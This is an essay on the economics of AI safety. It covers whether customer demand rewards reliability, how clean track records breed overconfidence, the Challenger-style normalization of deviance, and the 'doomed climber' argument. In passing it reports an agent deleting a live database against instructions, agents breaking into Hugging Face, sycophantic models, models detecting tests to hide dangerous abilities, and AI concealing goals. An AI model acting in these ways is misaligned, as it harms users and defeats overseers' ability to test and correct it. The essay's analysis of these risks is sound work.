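Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, k is the amount the agency adds, and b reflects how expensive accidents are. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's general data suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own data. β determines how fast accidents fall as the data grows, and a is the cost that safety training cannot remove.

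Each agency adds data until the next unit would cost more than it saves, which gives it a preferred level of safety. It supplies whatever part of that level the provider doesn't. If the preferred level is 10 and the provider's training contributes 4, the agency adds 6. If the provider's contribution rises to 6, the agency adds only 4 and has as many accidents as before. This complete crowding out ends only when the provider's contribution passes 10.

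The provider profits from a safer model because clients that can spend less on safety will pay a higher fee. Under a flat subscription, the provider's share of each client's gain depends on the provider's bargaining power. Suppose it collects half and has ten clients. An improvement worth $1 million to each client brings the provider $5 million, so it will make the improvement if it costs $4 million but not if it costs $7 million. The improvement is worth $10 million to the clients combined, so they could fund it together even at $7 million, but each negotiates alone. Under these assumptions, moving some of the clients' existing liability to the provider would not help, because the provider would recover the cost through its fees.

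Competition gives the agencies another reason to spend on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so it gains more than the industry does. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes, with β = 1 and a provider that does little safety training. It uses 100 for the level that two competitors choose.

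| Competing agencies | Safety level each chooses | Level that would maximize the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

When ten firms compete, they choose twice as much safety as would maximize the industry's profit, but a third less than when two compete. Each of the ten sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents. With more clients, the provider also earns more fees from each improvement, which can eventually push total safety back up.

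Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and the main analysis leaves out harm to the agencies' customers beyond what it costs the agencies. In the model, the provider cannot respond to a safety gain by releasing something more capable, so the model cannot show the offset that matters most for AI developers. It does allow an offset through volume, because safer AI makes bookings cheaper and agencies sell more of them. Suppose the chatbot harms 10 customers in every 1,000 bookings, and lower costs raise bookings from 1,000 to 1,150. If safety training prevents 9 of every 10 harms, the total falls from 10 to 1.15, and the extra bookings offset about 2% of the expected reduction. If training prevents only 1 in 10, the total rises to 10.35, an offset of 135%.

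Clients' threat to buy elsewhere also has little effect on safety in Tsoy's model, where providers profit from safety because clients share their savings with them. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing their spending on safety, as long as clients found it hard to switch.

### What buyers do about unreliable AI

Businesses care about reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed people working on 86 such systems. In the survey, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Interviewed teams tested several models on their own tasks and picked the one that performed best, so a developer whose model is unreliable can lose a sale. The sample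 leaned towards the researchers' professional networks and covered systems that had succeeded well enough to reach users.

These buyers also limited what their agents could do. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let agents read data but not change it, or ran them in an isolated copy of the real system.

A more recent survey suggests that buyers have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organizations using autonomous agents said their organizations let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. Among respondents whose organizations tested AI before release, 61% had seen a system pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the previous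 year. Those failures may explain the caution, but the survey did not establish a cause, and the July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Only 11% expected safety and policy checks to be their fastest-growing spending on reliability, while 30% chose human review.

Customers who distrust an AI supplier can still find it hard to leave. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October survey, in which 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced the model in a working product said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. After the swap, 45% either had to rework the product because performance dropped or went back to the old model. A supplier can therefore become somewhat less reliable before its customers leave. Customers partly protect themselves by using several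 suppliers. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company in an earlier survey ran three platforms for managing agents, partly because it did not fully trust any one supplier's security.

Many companies also buy AI that makes frequent mistakes. VentureBeat reports that AI is spreading into tax, mortgage processing and legal reasoning, where its accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%. AI with this error rate can still be worth buying if checking its work takes less time than doing the work by hand.

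Companies sometimes change their products in response to complaints. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding company, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to touch it. The customer publicized the incident, and Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them.

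Customers do not always want the safer product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less, many users demanded the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

If buyers rewarded reliability strongly, it should have improved about as fast as capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on open-ended research tasks.

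The difference between accuracy and reliability is clearest in the paper's measure of consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has an even chance on every task and scores 0. A business can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

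Recent models improved much more in some aspects than in others. They were better at judging their own chance of success, and they were much less likely to break customer-service rules, such as by changing an account without permission. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for these qualities deliberately. That fits the idea that developers fix what customers notice, but customers also notice being charged or refunded the wrong amount, which was the most common remaining violation.

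METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has contrary evidence. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and METR expects the same at higher rates. It does not measure 99% success, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

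Both findings can be true. Suppose an agent that used to complete half of its one-hour tasks now completes 90% of them, along with half of its five-hour tasks. The agent is much more reliable for customers who still give it one-hour tasks, but those who move on to five-hour tasks see the same failure rate as before, with more work at stake in each failure.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A buyer who relied on benchmarks could therefore give an agent tasks that are far too long for it. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, which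 makes it hard for customers to reward the more reliable product.

### Why airlines are an easier case

Airline passengers are better placed than AI customers to punish unsafe companies. Crashes are hard to miss, public investigators publish their causes, and another airline often flies the same route. But the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal crash cost an American airline's shareholders only about 1% of the company's value on average, much less than it cost society. They also found that crashes had little or no effect on demand for the airline's flights before deregulation in 1978, and only weak evidence of an effect afterwards.

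Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost market value after crashes that were their fault, but not after other crashes. In 1998, Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal found that rivals sharing many routes with the airline that crashed tended to benefit, while those sharing few tended to lose. This suggests that some passengers switched airlines and others flew less.

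Buyers of AI may find it harder to assign blame, because a failure can come from the model, the software around it or the user's instructions. They may then lose confidence in AI generally. If a developer has a quarter of the market and its failure reduces every developer's sales by the same percentage, it bears only a quarter of the loss. Each developer then has too little reason to prevent such failures, though it has a reason to share safety methods with its rivals. The problem is smaller for faults that are easy to demonstrate, such as a chatbot refusing a harmless request that another answers, because customers can choose the better product.

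Rare failures are much harder to compare. Suppose one model causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks and another once in a million. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a month would wait about eight years, on average, for the first model to fail. It would probably choose between the two models on price and speed long before then.

Buyers have little reason to switch to a safer product if the harm falls on strangers, even when the difference in safety is clear. The study of British financial firms found no reputational loss in such cases. Some customers, such as scammers, may even prefer the more dangerous model because it refuses less.

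### A dependable agent gets more to do

Reliability can also lead customers to take more risk. The ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found restrict what agents can do, and a more reliable agent gives customers a reason to relax them. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. Once an agent meets a company's standard for working alone, the company may remove the person who checks its work.

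Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of the mistakes, so 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake. If a better agent makes a mistake in only 1% of tasks, keeping the reviewer would cut the rate of uncaught mistakes to 0.05%. Removing the reviewer would instead raise it to 1%, twice the original rate. This would offset about 211% of the expected safety gain, before counting any extra tasks the company gives the agent. The company may still benefit overall, because it no longer pays the reviewer.

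Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early. Customers can restore human review after failures, as some in Plumb's survey may have done, but only if they notice the failures and can bear the consequences.

Customer demand works best against frequent failures that hurt the paying customer and have an obvious source, such as wrong refunds, deleted files and broken code. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the safety gain on each of these tasks, though total harm can still rise if customers hand over more work or stop checking it. Demand does much less to prevent scams, deepfakes and attacks on other companies, and almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe that no customer has yet experienced. A hospital would soon replace a model that kept getting prescriptions wrong, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that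 is harder to use to make a biological weapon.

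## Harms that stay hidden until a catastrophe

Customers cannot punish a failure that has not happened yet, and a developer cannot learn from it. Drivers adjust to a safer car because they keep finding out how safe it is, by feeling the tyres grip, having near misses and occasionally crashing. If they have overestimated their new brakes, they will learn otherwise after a few frightening stops. Waymo can correct itself in a similar way from its crash record. But if a hazard gives no sign until it kills thousands of people, a developer can respond only to what it believes about the danger, based on tests and on nothing having gone wrong so far.

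Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If newer models recognize the test and the test catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, the chance rises to about 8%, but the company will still think it is 3%. As in Trammell's model, this overconfidence will lead the company to take more risk, and in this case nothing corrects the overconfidence.

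### What a clean record is worth

If each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that 20 releases will pass without one. If the risk is only 0.1% per release, that chance is 98%. A company that initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should still think there is a 45% chance that the risk is 1% after 20 releases without a catastrophe. It would need about 300 such releases to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%.

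A clean record can therefore hide a large offset. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe per release from 1% to 0.5%, but the company responds with much bolder releases that raise it to 2%, an offset of 300%. There would still be about a 67% chance that the next 20 releases pass without a catastrophe, in which case managers would probably conclude that the safeguard had worked.

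These figures assume every release is equally dangerous. If the risk instead starts at 0.01% and doubles with each release, there is about a 90% chance that all of the first ten will pass safely. The eleventh will be about as dangerous as the first ten combined.

### Normalization of deviance

Organizations can also miss a danger that does give warnings. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* points out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day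 for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all return safely, so their success was weak evidence for the managers' view that the risk was lower. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

But NASA had other evidence besides whether the shuttles came back. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to its full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, and that nobody understood why it varied. He wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through.

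He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in the same way. NASA apparently began by approving an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA let the blades run up to the earliest time at which it had found a crack. It then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke.

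The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. Each time engineers found damage, they investigated it, made a repair and judged the remaining risk acceptable. They compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan's later preface to the book (Vaughan, 2015) describes a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

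Vaughan's account differs from Peltzman's theory because nobody at NASA knowingly traded safety for speed. It is closer to Rasmussen's account of drift, but it also explains how people can study a warning carefully and still become less worried by it.

### Does it describe AI companies?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same process and identifies four causes. Under pressure to produce, companies stop a launch only if someone proves it is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance, divisions within an organization keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers lose their independence.

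They draw these causes from Challenger and two other disasters. Before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers.

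For AI, they point to the race between companies, to safety researchers who resigned because they thought products were taking priority over safety, and to companies that write and enforce their own safety rules. They also argue that each model released without disaster makes stricter standards harder to defend.

Pressure to produce clearly fits AI companies, and false assurance is a real danger because no AI catastrophe has yet contradicted it. The evidence for blocked warnings is weaker. Some researchers resigned because managers had heard their concerns and gone ahead anyway, which differs from the blocked warnings at Three Mile Island. The loss of independent oversight fits least well, since AI companies had very little of it to lose and are supposed to gain some under the White House accord.

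Barkett and colleagues also chose organizations that had already suffered a disaster, so their cases cannot show how often the same pressures lead to one. They acknowledge this, and accept that the evidence from AI companies is also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from normalizing danger, they suggest looking at why companies change their safety rules. Companies that are learning will revise the rules in response to new safety information, while companies that are normalizing danger will loosen them in response to competitors.

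The record so far is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of competition, but it did so openly and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's standard slipped without anyone noticing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring rather than treating the warning as normal. The companies' responses to the fourth or fifth such incident will be better evidence.

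### The doomed climber

Three philosophers have argued that safety measures could make an AI catastrophe worse even if they work as intended and nobody becomes complacent. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not save her, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They apply this to AI using four premises:

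1. AI will certainly fail at some point. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. The argument does not cover safeguards like sterilizing a scalpel, which does not help the scalpel become more dangerous.

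Unlike risk compensation, this argument doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. The climber can keep the same pace, and the chalk only delays her fall. If AI grows more powerful at the same rate with or without a safeguard, the safeguard lowers the risk in any given year, with an offset of 0%. The extra harm comes later, because the first failure involves a more powerful system. The argument therefore applies even to a company that was never under binding restraint.

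In one of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider, optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a programmer or an off switch, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. They add that even if AI helps with safety, there will be periods when danger outpaces safety, and one such period may be enough for a catastrophe.

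Others hope to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that such measures could contain a catastrophe. Undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. A measure that also delays failure, or makes its timing less predictable, could let AI become more powerful before the failure happens. They concede that handholds fixed to the cliff might be worth providing, because the climber could grab them as she fell.

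The remaining replies are that people might learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one, and that the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too, and that the benefits are very uncertain.

The best of these replies uses an example from Cappelen and colleagues themselves. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be much deadlier. They answer that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but if the city's risk stays the same, losing the village would have to cut the town's risk by about seven percentage points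 before it saved any lives overall. Their argument needs evidence that early AI disasters would prevent later ones to at least that degree, and they do not provide it.

### Is failure certain?

Suppose AI becomes steadily more powerful, so that a first failure would do one unit of damage in year one, two units in year two, and so on. Suppose also that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 10%. The table includes only the first failure.

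| How long the danger lasts | Chance of failure without the safeguard | Expected damage | Chance of failure with it | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 1.7 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 89% | 3.4 | 65% | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 99% | 4.7 | 88% | 6.4 |
| Forever | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 10.0 |

The safeguard reduces expected damage if the danger ends within about 12 years, and increases it if the danger lasts longer. The argument therefore holds only if failure remains very likely even with the safeguard, though it need not be certain.

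The long-run chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the annual risk keeps falling. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century and near certainty over a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never passes 2%. If every safeguard is fallible, it is plausible that the annual risk never falls below some fixed level, but only while people keep building more powerful systems. They could stop building them or find a lasting solution.

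The table also assigns no value to the years before the failure. If a disaster would kill everyone whenever it came, delaying it from year five to year ten would give people five more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause a failure that bad.

### Using accidents as warnings

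In a later paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne make an argument much closer to risk compensation. They say that perfectly safe AI would not stay safe, because researchers would give up a little control for a large increase in power. They also describe a scenario in which a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and a later system that can evade the safeguard destroys humanity. They recommend that people use accidents and near accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research.

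Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might not follow. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a large one might come too late. Worse, there may be no warning if an AI system hides its goals until it is powerful enough to act on them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make use of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause or allow them.

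Another critic, Svarc (2025), argues in *Defending Alignment* that they have not shown that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. They answer that they claimed only that failure was likely enough to worry about, not that it was certain. That position is reasonable but weaker than the first premise of the climber argument.

Readers of a forum post about the original paper by Cappelen and colleagues raised two more practical objections. One thought the paper had overlooked pausing AI development, a safety measure that stops companies from building more powerful AI. Another said that companies were rushing ahead without any promising way to control advanced AI. If so, withholding safety measures would not hold them back.

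### Substitutes for accidents

Near misses are the most useful substitute for data on catastrophes, because they can reveal a danger before anyone dies. Suppose one release in ten has a near miss, and one near miss in ten turns into a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 1% per release. Over 20 releases, a company has an 18% chance of seeing a catastrophe but an 88% chance of seeing at least one near miss. If near misses become more common after a new safeguard, the company may be able to detect offsetting risk-taking in time to reverse it.

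Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. The laws in California and New York cover critical incidents, but many useful warnings will come from smaller ones. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like American aviation's, in which staff can report problems anonymously and without blame. They also want investigators to be independent of both the companies and their regulator and to publish their findings in full, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

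Outside evaluators can look for dangers that have not yet caused even a near miss. Barkett and colleagues would require new evidence of safety for each more capable system, and would let people who are not under pressure to ship a system stop its release. This would help prevent false assurance, because a company could no longer rely on the fact that its earlier models did no harm.

But evaluators who find nothing may have missed the problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that flaws often escape testers, especially those with limited time or access. A company could measure how often its evaluators miss problems by secretly training dangerous behaviours into copies of a model and asking the evaluators to find them. If they found only six out of ten, the company would know that a clean report doesn't justify a much bolder release. Even that result might overstate the evaluators' ability, because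 an AI system that is trying to hide something could be harder to catch than a flaw that an engineer planted.
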